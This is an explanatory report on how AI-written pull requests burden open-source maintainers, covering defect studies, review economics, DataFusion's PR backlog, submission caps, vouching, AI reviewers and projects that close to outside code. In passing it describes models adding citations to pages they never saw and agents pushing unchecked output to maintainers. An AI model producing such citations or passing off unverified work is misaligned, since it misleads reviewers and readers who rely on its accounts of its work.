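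Some reviewers probably demand extra evidence for AI-written PRs, while many developers probably merge their own agent's work within minutes. Agents and people also do different tasks. Kraishan suggests that people may give agents small, well-defined jobs, which would make the agents' record after merging look better than if they did the work people keep for themselves.

Whatever review the agents' PRs received, some were merged with problems that a static analyser could detect. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) analysed 1,210 merged bug fixes by the same generation of agents, comparing the code before and after each merge. Of these fixes, 190 (16%) introduced at least one new finding. Most findings concerned maintainability, such as repeated text or overly complicated functions, but 48 were bugs, and the analyser gave 41 of those its highest severity rating. The study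 had no human PRs for comparison, so the results are a reason to run an analyser before merging but don't show that agents' code needs it more than people's code does.

None of these studies controlled how closely reviewers checked the PRs, so they can't show whether equal scrutiny is enough. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning PRs to a lighter or closer review, hiding who wrote them, and counting confirmed fixes over the next six months.

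### Do the results apply to the models of late 2026?

The code in these studies is mostly from the first half of 2025. Kraishan's PRs and those in *Who Finishes the Job?* date from December 2024 to July 2025, and Rahman, Begoug and Shihab used PRs merged before August 2025. Xia and Miller's data run to May 2026, but only lines merged by early December 2025 could be followed for a full 180 days. This delay is unavoidable because a model released in November 2026 can't have six months of data until May 2027.

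The mix of tools is also out of date. Claude Code had already made hundreds of thousands of public commits by October 2025, but *Who Finishes the Job?* could follow only 63 Claude Code PRs for 30 days, and Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tracked only 31.

Newer models probably submit fewer defective changes. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 tasks on which older models had made errors, its code had about as many flaws as people's, although more of its functions had security findings. Agents may also have improved during 2025. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found that developers changed Devin's code about as soon as people's over the whole study period, but later than people's among PRs merged after mid-May (hazard ratio 0.61). The second result comes from only 133 Devin PRs, and newer human PRs may also differ from older ones.

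The fix rate after merging could stay the same or rise even as models improve. The number of agent PRs is growing quickly, and rushed reviewers catch a smaller share of defects. Developers also tend to give more capable agents harder work. For these reasons, neither the 4.0% of lines nor the 3.68% of PRs is a good forecast for late 2026.

A project could try to measure the difference by recording which merged PRs later needed a fix. But for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 3.68% and 2.34%, it would need about 2,500 merged PRs from AI and as many from humans. Few projects have that many, and by the time one does, its contributors will probably be using newer models.

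## What review costs maintainers

Studies of merged code leave out the hours that maintainers spend on submissions they reject. AI tools have reduced the work of writing a submission much more than the work of understanding one. A project can therefore lose time on AI-written PRs even if everything it merges is sound.

### When is a review worth the time?

Suppose a useful change saves a maintainer five hours of work and a review takes her one hour. If a PR has a chance u of being useful, she gains 5u − 1 hours on average by reviewing it, which is positive only if u is above 20%. At 40% she gains an hour per review, and at 15% she loses 15 minutes.

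Bad merges raise this threshold. If 5% of her reviews lead her to merge a change that takes ten hours to repair, she loses another half hour per review on average, and u has to exceed 30%. A PR above the threshold may still wait. If she has ten hours a week and thirty PRs worth reviewing, she does best to start with those most likely to be useful, which usually come from people she knows.

Contributors make a similar calculation. Suppose a merge is worth two hours of work to a contributor. When a PR took her an hour to prepare, submitting it was worthwhile only if its chance of being merged was above 50%, so most of what she sent was well above the maintainer's 20% threshold. If an agent cuts that hour to three minutes, submitting is worthwhile at any chance above 2.5%. She now has reason to send PRs with a chance between 2.5% and 20%, even though they aren't worth the maintainer's time to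 review. The hour of preparation was what Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, calls "a natural gating mechanism".

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes the result as a tragedy of the commons. In the standard example, each herder gains by adding an animal to a shared pasture, but overgrazing harms everybody, so the herders ruin the pasture. Here the shared resource is reviewers' time and expertise. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody in the example can keep animals out, whereas a maintainer can close a PR unread. But a maintainer who closes PRs unread also loses the useful ones.

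A quick check can make a queue of mostly useless PRs worth reviewing, if it rarely discards the useful ones. Suppose 100 PRs arrive and 15 are useful. Reviewing them all takes a maintainer 100 hours, and the useful ones save her 75. If she first spends six minutes on each and discards 60 of the 85 useless ones, she spends 10 hours on checks and 40 on reviews, for a net gain of 25 hours. If the check also discards five useful PRs, her gain shrinks to five hours.

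### Apache DataFusion in autumn 2026

Apache DataFusion, a query engine that other data systems build on, had about 300 open PRs in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first DataFusion PR each month more than tripled from June to October. Andrew Lamb, a DataFusion maintainer, describes the increase in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026).

Lamb used to believe that anyone who had learned DataFusion, Rust and the project's procedures well enough to open a PR deserved a review. That effort showed the contributor's commitment to the project, and Lamb's review showed the project's commitment in return. He later concluded that most new PRs came from short prompts to coding agents, probably with little or no human checking. He can't see how contributors worked, but the pace of submissions supports his conclusion. One account opened 12 DataFusion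 PRs in under three hours, and some accounts had submitted more than 500 PRs.

He lists three common faults in AI-generated code that is otherwise correct: it solves the wrong problem, solves a problem nobody has, or patches a symptom without fixing the cause. In a footnote he concedes that all three are common in PRs written entirely by people. But maintainers were now receiving more of these PRs, and contributors had put less effort into them.

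The influx of PRs also used up machine time. DataFusion ran its automatic tests on every contributor's PR, and on some days in the autumn test jobs took more than seven hours to start. The maintainers moved these tests to contributors' forks, where they use the contributors' computing allowance, and the wait fell to minutes.

After a community discussion, the project limited people without write access to three open non-draft PRs at a time. The rule doesn't mention AI. It makes contributors choose which of their changes matter most, so maintainers learn something about their priorities. The project also asked agents not to open PRs without meaningful human oversight.

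Lamb also began closing PRs much faster. He used a script to find unusually prolific authors, and closed their PRs when they left review comments unanswered or replied with clearly unedited agent output. He had always been reluctant to close PRs, but came to think such contributors were in effect stealing his attention.

On 1 December the number of open PRs was still climbing. A per-person limit doesn't restrict how many people submit PRs, and the number of first-time authors had risen sharply. The backlog might have grown faster without the new rules, but a single project has no comparison group to show this.

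The flood also hurt regular contributors. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), written in October, Lamb says he often took weeks to get back to them, partly because he tends to start too many things at once. He used to favour newcomers because the project needed people to write code and teaching them was an investment. He now favours PRs from people who use the software, earlier contributors and accounts with an established history, as well as PRs that other contributors have already approved.

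These criteria apply whether or not AI wrote the code, so they also affect a newcomer who wrote her first patch by hand. They make reviews harder to get without raising the standard for the code. Lamb acknowledges that newcomers need reviews to build the record that would earn them reviews. He is confident that motivated people will find a way, but it is too early to know whether they will.

### When good work is too expensive to check

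One DataFusion PR was meant to speed up reading Bloom filters, small indexes that can show that a value is absent from part of a file. It changed more than 1,200 lines, including about 400 lines of tests. In *Transcript Testing* (2026), Lamb calls those tests excellent by the standards of human-written PRs. They fully covered the new behaviour, and his own agent approved them.

He still found the PR exhausting to verify. To find out what the program read from storage before and after the change, he had to work through hundreds of lines of mostly unrelated setup and translate internal counter values into actual reads.

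Lamb and another contributor solved this with a different kind of test. The program writes a plain list of what it does, such as reading a file's footer and then one column, and the test compares this list with the expected one. A reviewer can read the list to see the effect of the change. The version they merged changed 191 lines, compared with 1,200 in the original. That comparison may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because they built the new tests in a separate PR, but the merged change was far easier to check.

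In terms of the earlier calculation, Lamb reduced the work of reviewing, and u was probably high all along. He similarly asked another contributor to read the comments in their own PR and put them in their own words. After a few rounds, the PR shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Both requests would be reasonable for handwritten code, though few people would have typed that much by hand.

A series of small fixes can also create more work for maintainers than they would expect from reviewing each one. Several contributors sent DataFusion patches that added special cases for particular kinds of nested query. Each patch handled the kind of query it targeted but introduced bugs that gave wrong results elsewhere. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and started work on a general design.

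Even short, correct PRs can exceed a project's capacity for review. If maintainers can review 20 PRs a week and receive 25 sound ones, the backlog grows by 260 in a year. A higher quality standard would not reduce that backlog, because the PRs are already sound. Better models don't solve the problem either, because, as Baltes and colleagues point out, total review time grows with the number of contributions as long as a person has to check any part of each one. They note that even accurate AI-assisted security reports can take up too much time when they are long and repetitive.

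A project can respond to bad code by asking for better code, but if it gets more good code than its maintainers can review, it has to limit submissions, decide which to read first, or ask for changes that take less time to check.

### Workload across many projects

DataFusion is one project, and its maintainer wrote about it because things had gone badly. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in about 1.2 million PRs from 294 popular repositories, covering January 2023 to December 2025. They removed accounts whose names marked them as bots, so the data cover PRs from ordinary accounts.

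No comparable group of projects was unaffected by AI, so the study compared the 2025 data with a forecast. A statistical model estimated the usual level and weekly variation of each measure from 2023 and 2024, then projected them into 2025 as though nothing had changed.

| Contributors | PRs compared with forecast | Extra PRs per week | Merge ratio compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +6.8% | 520 | −1.1% |
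| Recurring | +6.9% | 497 | −3.5% |
| One-time | +5.8% | 25 | −18.2% |

For contributors who submitted only once to a project, the share of PRs merged fell from roughly half to about four in ten. They sent more PRs than the model forecast, but projects appear to have merged about 13% fewer of them. Across all contributors, the number of merged PRs rose by 5% to 6%.

Almost all of the extra PRs came from recurring contributors, not newcomers. Many of them may not have reached volunteer maintainers. Kibana, a data dashboard from the company Elastic, went from an average of 364 PRs a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, a rise equal to about a third of the extra PRs in the whole sample.

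The exact percentages deserve some caution because the overall fall in the merge ratio is smaller than the fall for either group. It should lie between the two, since the mix of contributors barely changed. The model forecast each series separately, which may explain the inconsistency.

Afroz and colleagues also couldn't observe who used AI, and other things changed in 2025. When they reran the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024, they found no significant effect on PRs, which makes the later shift more believable. They did find effects on issues, so their results for issues are weaker. Their data end before agent activity accelerated in 2026. The number of PRs that maintainers explicitly flagged as slop didn't peak until May of that year, according to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026).

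*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes et al., 2026) analysed 1,154 posts from 15 Reddit and Hacker News discussions in which developers used the phrase "AI slop". One team reported 30 PRs a day for six reviewers. At an hour per PR, each reviewer would spend five hours a day on review. These complaints show what the work is like, but not what proportion of teams have the problem, because people who use the phrase are probably unhappy already.

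Baltes and colleagues propose that projects require evidence for every contribution before reviewing it, whatever its declared origin. Contributors would state which AI tools they used, what they checked by hand and how they tested the change. A documentation fix might need only a short description, while a change to login code would need tests and a detailed explanation. When reviewers are short of time, every code change would need both.

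This proposal moves some of the work back to the contributor. Nobody has tested whether it saves time overall, and Baltes and colleagues ask projects to measure review effort and defects before and after adopting it.

### Why some maintainers welcome AI fixes

Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, has had a much better experience. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. The early AI fixes he found in other people's copies of the project covered up symptoms and weren't worth merging. Over the past year, he says, these fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right.

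Many of the people who now send him patches would once have sent only a bug report, which he might have acted on if he had a free evening. He sees each PR as a starting point from somebody who met a real problem while using the software and cared enough to look for a solution. If a contributor disappears after sending a fix for a critical bug, the maintainer can tidy up the code and merge it himself.

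De Icaza and Lamb disagree less than their titles suggest. Lamb puts actual users first because they know which changes are useful and have a reason to keep working on them. Most of de Icaza's contributors seem to be such users. By contrast, the owner of an account that opens 12 PRs in three hours is unlikely to have run into 12 problems in their daily work.

Opinions differ on what a rough patch is worth. Lamb points out that he can refine AI-generated code himself, without a contributor passing messages between him and a model. If his own agent could produce the same fix in an hour, somebody else's patch would save him at most an hour, so he would gain no time by spending an hour reviewing it. But a maintainer can't ask an agent to fix a bug she doesn't know about. The patch may be valuable to her mainly because it reports the bug, in which case a clear bug report might serve her nearly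 as well.

De Icaza also describes people who paste a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and paste back its reply. He says even an occasional encounter with this can enrage a maintainer, but he would rather coach these contributors than ban their tools. Coaching is easier for a small library. In a Linux Foundation survey, slop affected large projects most, and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

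De Icaza has also faced a strict rule as a contributor. He offered the game engine Godot a small bug fix that his team had already used in production, and disclosed that he had worked with AI. Godot rejected it under its AI rules. The fix was a trial for 60 to 80 other improvements, which his team can easily keep in its own version. Godot saved the time it would have spent reviewing them, but it may have turned away an unusually good set of patches. De Icaza thinks Godot's wish to protect volunteers is understandable.

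### Can AI do the reviewing?

If models make code less work to write, they might also make it less work to review. De Icaza has Claude and ChatGPT review a patch before he reads it line by line. He says they routinely find design flaws and rare side effects that would take him hours to trace. He pays for these reviews himself because many contributors can't afford the best models.

Such a tool changes the review time in the earlier calculation. Suppose it shortens the maintainer's reading from 60 minutes to 40, and she spends ten minutes checking its comments. A review then takes 50 minutes, and a PR is worth reviewing if it has at least a 17% chance of being useful, down from 20%. If the tool's comments are often wrong and checking them takes 30 minutes, a review takes 70 minutes and the threshold rises to 23%.

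Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied what happened when maintainers began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer, released in February 2025. Their data cover 3,937 repositories, mostly in Python, from March 2024 to February 2026. They compared how work changed for 689 maintainers who adopted the tool with how it changed for those who hadn't, or hadn't yet.

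After adopting Copilot review, maintainers reviewed about 10% more PRs, with about 14% more comments per PR. PRs from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while PRs from bots kept rising. Human PRs that Copilot reviewed merged slightly faster than PRs it hadn't reviewed (hazard ratio 1.04), while bot PRs it reviewed merged more slowly (0.79). Most of these bots were conventional ones, so the second figure is weak evidence about coding agents. Copilot's speed advantage shrank as PRs got larger.

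Xu and colleagues conclude that AI review makes each review more efficient but increases the total burden by attracting more submissions. This is plausible, but they counted PRs and comments, not hours. A maintainer who reviews 10% more PRs might be overloaded, or might be getting through more work in the same time. Maintainers also chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have adopted it because they expected a busy period.

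In many cases, AI reviewers already work without a visible human reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 agent PRs with 5,574 human PRs from the same repositories, using AIDev data from 2025.

| | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Received any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Of those reviewed: by agents only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
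| Of those reviewed: by people only | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Of those reviewed: by both | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| All PRs with any recorded human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The gap in agent-only review is less than five percentage points, and people took part in reviewing about 30% of both kinds of PR, so these projects weren't withholding human attention from agents in particular. Most PRs of either kind have no recorded human reviewer, but some maintainers will have read the code and merged it without commenting, and Duma and colleagues had no way to count them.

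About a quarter of human comments on agent PRs were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human PRs. Some of these instructions may have come from the developer who launched the agent, in which case they weren't independent review.

Newer data also suggest that a few very active people account for much of the unreviewed AI work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of PRs without signs of AI. The rate for PRs with such signs was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting the results by contributor.

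Many maintainers don't trust AI to decide what they read. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which measures they would be likely to adopt. Stricter automatic tests were chosen by 73%, checking that contributors understand their work by 67%, and AI reviewers as a first filter by 48%.

Lamb uses an agent to help with reviews but objects to treating its approval as sufficient. He writes that maintainers increasingly seem to approve PRs only because a coding agent has done so, and that the code gets worse as a result. An AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code. But his objection would hold even if the reviewer found every bug, because somebody would still have to decide whether a change suits the whole system and whether the project wants to maintain it.

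Lamb now tries to review approved PRs before they are merged, and he asks for changes much more often than he used to. This catches some of what agents and hurried colleagues let through, but it means he is reviewing work that others have already approved.

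## Limits on who may submit

To keep their queues manageable, many projects have added controls that apply before review. Most of these controls don't mention AI, though AI is often the reason a project adopts them.

| Control | What it checks | Cost to an honest contributor | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on open PRs | How many PRs one account has waiting | A delay, if she has several fixes ready | Use a second account, or spread PRs across many projects |
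| Collaborators only | Whether the account has write access | She can't submit until the project gives her that access | Take over a collaborator's account |
| Vouching | Whether a maintainer has endorsed the account | She must introduce herself and wait | Behave well until endorsed |
| Prior discussion | Whether the project wants the change | She may wait weeks for permission to send a ten-line fix | Have an agent write the issue as well |
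| Proof of testing | Whether somebody seems to have run the change | A few minutes for most small fixes | Have an agent produce the proof, or invent it |
| No outside PRs | Whether the submitter is a maintainer | Her code can't get in, however good it is | Become a maintainer under false pretences |

GitHub once offered only temporary restrictions. *Introducing temporary interaction limits* describes a setting that let maintainers shut out some users for 24 hours while an argument cooled down. In 2026, GitHub added controls that stay in place.

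In June, GitHub began letting projects limit how many PRs each person without write access may have open at once (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Anyone at the limit must close a PR or get one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. PRs opened by an AI agent count toward the limit (GitHub, *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*). Since August, an organisation has been able to set one limit for all its projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

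Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, told GitHub that enthusiastic users were already sending many near-identical PRs before AI made the problem worse. A cap suits that problem well. It does little about a crowd of people who send one PR each, and nothing about someone who opens PRs in hundreds of projects, which GitHub acknowledges. It also limits only how many PRs an account has open at once, so with a cap of three and a maintainer who closes bad PRs within six hours, one account could still send a dozen a day.

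Exempting trusted people is also risky. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* (2026), a message to fellow maintainers of the mapping program GRASS, Choinière explains leaving the exemption list empty so the cap would still apply if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account.

Projects can also turn off PRs or restrict them to collaborators, according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). Collaborators are people with write access, so a project that restricts PRs this way can't let a promising newcomer submit a single patch without also giving them write access. GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) announced the same restriction for issues, so a project can now prevent outsiders from opening either PRs or issues.

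Vouching is a middle option. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* describes Vouch, a tool by the developer of Ghostty. A project using it keeps a list of approved accounts in a text file. When someone opens a PR, a program checks the list and can close the PR if their account is missing. A maintainer adds a person by commenting "vouch" or blocks them by commenting "denounce", according to the tool's documentation in ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026). In Ghostty, a newcomer can submit freely after one endorsement.

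Projects can also use each other's lists. This spares a known contributor from starting again at each project, but one maintainer's mistake or grudge could also affect her at the others. The program lets bot accounts through automatically, so maintainers who want to stop agents with such accounts need another rule.

The AI agent project goose asks for discussion before code, as Osinga (2026) describes in *Moving to issues as the new PRs*. Somebody reports a problem, and the maintainers decide whether to solve it. Contributors and maintainers then agree on a design and on how to verify the result. The issue is ready for an agent to write the code only after these steps, and maintainers close any PR that doesn't implement a ready issue. This is a lot of procedure for a small change such as a leap-day fix, but it prevents somebody from spending a week on a feature the project would never have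 accepted.

### What maintainers flag as slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose provide the best data on the PRs that these controls are meant to stop. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, they searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for PRs with "slop" or a similar term in the title or a label. They removed 173 false matches, such as projects where the word meant something else, and kept 1,786 PRs from 76 projects, opened between July 2024 and July 2026.

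Flagged PRs were rare until the second half of 2025. The monthly number then rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, and stayed near that level through the end of the data. Two projects account for 42% of the total, transformers (a library for running AI models) with 454 and click (a library for building command-line programs) with 291. Half of the affected projects had fewer than five.

Maintainers or others closed 97.9% of the flagged PRs without merging them, half of them within about six and a half hours. Eleven were merged. Authors disclosed AI use at the start in 13.9% of cases and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. The rest didn't necessarily hide AI use, because some may not have used it.

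Most flagged PRs were small, with a median of 37 changed lines in two files, so a size limit would have missed them. In click, 256 people opened the 291 flagged PRs, so limiting each person to one open PR would probably have kept out no more than 35. Requiring a link to an issue wouldn't have been enough either, since two thirds of the flagged PRs already had one. A project has to check, as goose does, that its maintainers have agreed to the change.

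Raskin and colleagues also recorded why maintainers flagged or closed each PR. Some PRs had several reasons.

| Main reasons given by maintainers | PRs |
|---|---|
| None | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| "Looks AI to me", with no other reason | 117 |
| Pointless change | 92 |
| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 |
| The author's profile | 82 |
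| Duplicated an open PR | 76 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 |
| Didn't fix the underlying problem | 64 |
| Inconsistent changes | 49 |
| Solved a problem that never occurs, or added a feature nobody had discussed | 46 |
| Failed to build | 42 |

Only about a quarter of the PRs (439) were closed without a reason, although the study's summary says most were. All but 100 of those came from transformers and click. The researchers suspect fatigue, but maintainers may also have agreed not to answer such PRs, or discussed them in private. The stated reason was an objection to AI on principle for only nine PRs. Bots flagged another 54 as looking AI-generated.

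The count is a lower bound for these 10,000 projects because the search misses bad AI-written PRs that maintainers delete or close with just "no thanks". Seven PRs disappeared from GitHub while the researchers were still studying them. The increase in 2026 is also hard to interpret, because "AI slop" became a popular phrase over the same period and maintainers may have started using it for PRs they would have closed anyway.

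Nobody knows how many of the flags were wrong. The researchers relied on each maintainer's judgment and had no independent record of who or what wrote the code. The high closure rate doesn't confirm that the flags were right, because a maintainer who has labelled a PR as slop is unlikely to merge it. Only 4.1% of PR authors protested, which is some evidence that most flags were fair, but a beginner whose first patch gets that label may leave without protesting.

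### Judging the sender or the work

Some checks depend only on who sent a PR. The transformers project uses a bot that flags new accounts and accounts that have copied an unusual number of projects in one day. GitHub plans to let projects lift the cap automatically for people with an earlier merged PR, an old enough account or membership of an organisation. Since April, maintainers have also been able to see each contributor's role in the list of PRs, before opening one, according to Maintainer Month (2026). The main attraction of these checks is that they take no reviewing time.

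But limits on new accounts also block newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a project receives 1,000 PRs, 300 of them from new accounts. If 40% of those and 5% of the rest are worthless, a block on new accounts stops 120 of the 155 worthless PRs. It also stops all 180 worthwhile PRs from new accounts.

Some evidence also weighs against assuming that newcomers who use AI do worse work. Gao and colleagues classed some PRs as joint human and AI work, and found that in 2025 projects merged 84.8% of these when the submitter owned no code in the project, compared with about 73% when the submitter did. For human PRs, submitters who owned code had the higher merge rate. Newcomers may have chosen easier tasks, and the classification depends on the type of account, so these results don't show that newcomers' code was better.

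Sender checks are also easy to pass, since a contributor can submit less often and wait for an account to age. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes three PRs from somebody who had done almost nothing on GitHub since late 2018. A minimum account age would have allowed them. All three used Claude to correct spelling or grammar in code comments, and Neil found the changes harmless and correct. He closed the PRs without comment because he thought the submitter wanted a better profile and didn't care about the project.

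Neil admits this may have been unreasonable. He was guessing at a motive, and a nervous beginner who starts with a typo fix looks much the same. His decision makes more sense as a way to save attention, because three typo fixes improve a program very little and merging them invites more. A project could get the same result by refusing all PRs that only correct comments, without having to guess why anyone sent them.

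Checks on the work avoid these problems. A program can test whether a change builds, and a maintainer can recognise a duplicate without knowing who sent it. But such checks don't catch much of what maintainers call slop. Failed builds, duplicates, problems already fixed and missing evidence of testing account for at most 203 PRs, or about 11%, in the study of flagged PRs. Some of the PRs closed without explanation may have had the same faults. But judging many of the other stated reasons, such as pointless or senseless changes, requires somebody who knows the project.

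Projects can at least make their automatic checks forgiving. Wiles reports that Django closes PRs that don't follow its guidelines and explains exactly what is wrong and how to fix it, which he says works surprisingly well. A newcomer loses a few minutes but can still contribute. An AI agent can follow the same instructions, so these checks filter out careless submissions more than AI submissions.

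Making submission less convenient may filter out more contributors. *I closed pull requests and issues on my projects, and I'm happier* (andros.dev) describes a developer's switch to taking patches by email. He reports getting two or three a week, all explained and tested. People willing to write an email are probably more committed, but some good contributors must also have given up, and he has no way to count them.

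It seems best to start by checking the work and applying the same cap on submissions to every outsider, and to use information about the submitter mainly to decide what to read first. Blocking new accounts is harder to defend, unless a flood of submissions would otherwise stop all review.

### Keeping simple tasks for people who will learn

Maintainers may refuse a correct patch because they wanted someone else to write it. Matplotlib's maintainers closed an AI agent's pull request in February because they had set the task aside for human newcomers. Robles and German found six projects, including LLVM and Firefox, that protect beginner tasks, and three, including CPython, that have stricter AI rules for people in mentoring programmes.

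The argument is that review is partly teaching. Suppose a maintainer could fix the leap-day bug herself in 15 minutes but spends two hours guiding a newcomer through it, an extra hour and 45 minutes. If one newcomer in 20 stays and later saves her 100 hours of work, each lesson saves her five hours on average. If most newcomers paste her comments into a chatbot and only one in 100 stays, each lesson saves her only one hour, and she would have done better to fix the bug alone. Zig's maintainers reason this way about first PRs. Robles and German quote the maintainers' complaint that reviewing AI-assisted work "does nothing to help them add new, confident, trustworthy contributors".

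Agents also make beginner tasks scarcer. People interviewed by Afroz and colleagues described contributors "monopolizing the simplest" issues that projects had labelled for newcomers. These tasks are small and well described, which also makes them the easiest to hand to an agent.

However, a user whose program crashes on 29 February gains nothing from waiting for a student to learn how to fix it. This seems a decisive reason not to reserve bugs that hurt people, and LLVM reserves mostly tasks that aren't urgent. Reserved tasks don't always reach learners either. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) cites research by Tan and colleagues in which people other than newcomers resolved many of them. A project could reserve a task for, say, a month and then let anyone take it.

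Lamb, the DataFusion maintainer, doubts that open source is still a good place to learn. If he is right, reserving tasks for newcomers delays fixes for little benefit. But projects still need people to replace today's maintainers, and someone who has never taken a patch through review has had little chance to show she could do the job. The argument for reserving tasks also supports a narrower rule than a ban on AI, because the purpose is for newcomers to learn. Someone who asks a model to explain the date code and then writes the fix herself may learn plenty.

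### Projects that use their own agents

Some projects refuse code from outsiders while their own maintainers use AI heavily. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) calls these projects stewardship communities. A small core writes the code, and everyone else can report bugs, describe what they need and join discussions. For example, OpenAI accepts outside code for its coding agent Codex only by invitation.

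The Ladybird browser project closed all its open public pull requests in June 2026 and stopped accepting new ones. Kling (2026), in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, writes that its maintainers use AI tools every day and that "whether code was typed by hand is beside the point". He no longer takes a substantial patch as a sign of good faith. A browser also runs untrusted material from the internet, so an attacker needs only one well-disguised flaw. Kling wants changes to come from people who will answer for them.

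Under this rule, Ladybird would turn away a stranger's handwritten fix and could merge the same fix from a maintainer's agent.

Osinga explains why an outsider's patch may now be worth so little. He thinks agents often write better code than first-time contributors. But an agent often just makes a series of plausible choices, which the maintainer then has to find and judge. If she has to do that work anyway, she could have used her own agent instead, as Lamb also noted.

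A maintainer's own agent may also have more information than outside contributors do. Symfony Language Tools adds support for the Symfony web framework to code editors. Its maintainer's agent keeps a record of past decisions and failed experiments, and can test changes on private applications that outsiders can't see. Symfony's *Experimenting with issue first open source contributions* therefore asks people for details of their problem instead of a patch, and welcomes issues prepared with an agent if the reporter has checked them. The main Symfony project still accepts pull requests.

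*PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes similar arrangements elsewhere. Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every outside PR and turns it into an issue or a discussion. Vercel, a cloud company, uses separate agents to reproduce bugs, fix them and review the fixes in its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. The toolkit had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open PRs in late June. Four weeks after introducing the system, Vercel reported that the agents wrote 25% to 35% of merged PRs and closed 70% to 80% of issues. These figures don't measure how many defects the agents introduced.

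Vercel engineer Lars Grammel says the team comes to trust an agent with a particular set of instructions once it has a record of fixing a certain kind of bug. Maintainers have long trusted regular human contributors for the same reason. Maintainers also know what such an agent was told and can correct its instructions after a mistake, but they don't know the instructions or record of a stranger's agent.

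These projects object to unknown submitters and the work of checking them, not to AI. Others object to AI itself, as the bans by Zig and SourceHut show. Robles and German found five projects with mixed rules, including Ghostty, that let trusted contributors use AI in ways they forbid to outsiders.

Not every project distrusts strangers' agents, though. Laravel, another web framework, turned off issues on most of its smaller packages and asked users to describe bugs to a coding agent and open a PR. Barnes, in *Taylor disabled GitHub Issues on most Laravel open-source packages*, quotes Laravel's creator as saying that poor code is fine because the PR still documents the problem and a proper fix can follow. *No more issues* (2026), written by a maintainer, argues that the change mainly benefits maintainers, not users. It asks people who only want to report a bug to have access to a coding agent.

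Closing a project to outside code has drawbacks that its maintainers may not notice for years. A user who needs an unusual feature can no longer write it and try to persuade the maintainers to accept it, so she has to ask them for it or maintain her own version. Robles and German also warn that when existing members choose who may contribute, they tend to choose people like themselves. A project with one maintainer and several good agents can look healthy until the maintainer leaves. These are predictions, since the arrangement is too new for anyone to have measured its effects.

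Osinga worries about the same outcome and wants goose to credit people as co-authors when they contribute substantially to reporting, designing or verifying a change. That would give newcomers a record that maintainers can judge even if they haven't written a patch, though they would get less practice writing patches.

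## Written contributions: articles, documentation and bug reports

People also contribute to shared projects by writing documentation, reporting bugs and editing encyclopedia articles, and models can now do all three. This work is hard to check automatically. CI can run hundreds of tests on a change to a date function within minutes, but no test fails when an article gives the wrong year. Automated tests can check the code examples in a manual but not the explanation around them.

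A false sentence can read as well as a true one. To check a sentence that cites a source, a reviewer has to open the source and find the passage.

### A real source that doesn't support the claim

Suppose somebody adds these two sentences to an encyclopedia article about leap years:

> In 1712, Sweden added a 30 February to complete its change to the Gregorian calendar. The extra day was unpopular with farm workers, who did another day's work for the same pay.

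Both sentences cite page 112 of a history of the calendar. The book is invented for this example, but Sweden did have a 30 February in 1712.

| Check | Result | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the book exist? | Yes | A catalogue search, which a program can do |
| Is it about the right subject? | Yes | Reading the title |
| Does page 112 support the first sentence? | No, it explains that Sweden added the day to go back to the older Julian calendar | Finding the book and reading the page |
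| Does page 112 support the second sentence? | No, it doesn't mention farm workers | The same |

The catalogue search would have caught an invented book, but a real book that doesn't support the claim is harder to spot because the paragraph passes every check that takes less than a minute. People make this mistake too, for example when they cite a book from memory. But a person who adds a page number has usually looked at the page, whereas a model can add one without having seen the book.

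Suppose an article has 30 citations and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take two and a half hours, but the reviewer has only 25 minutes, so she picks five at random. If 12 of the 30 are unsupported, she has a 94% chance of finding at least one. If only three are, her chance is 43%, and checking ten would raise it to 72%. Spot checks are therefore a good way to catch careless articles, whoever wrote them, but they often miss the errors in an article that has only a few.

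### Wikipedia's ban on AI-written text

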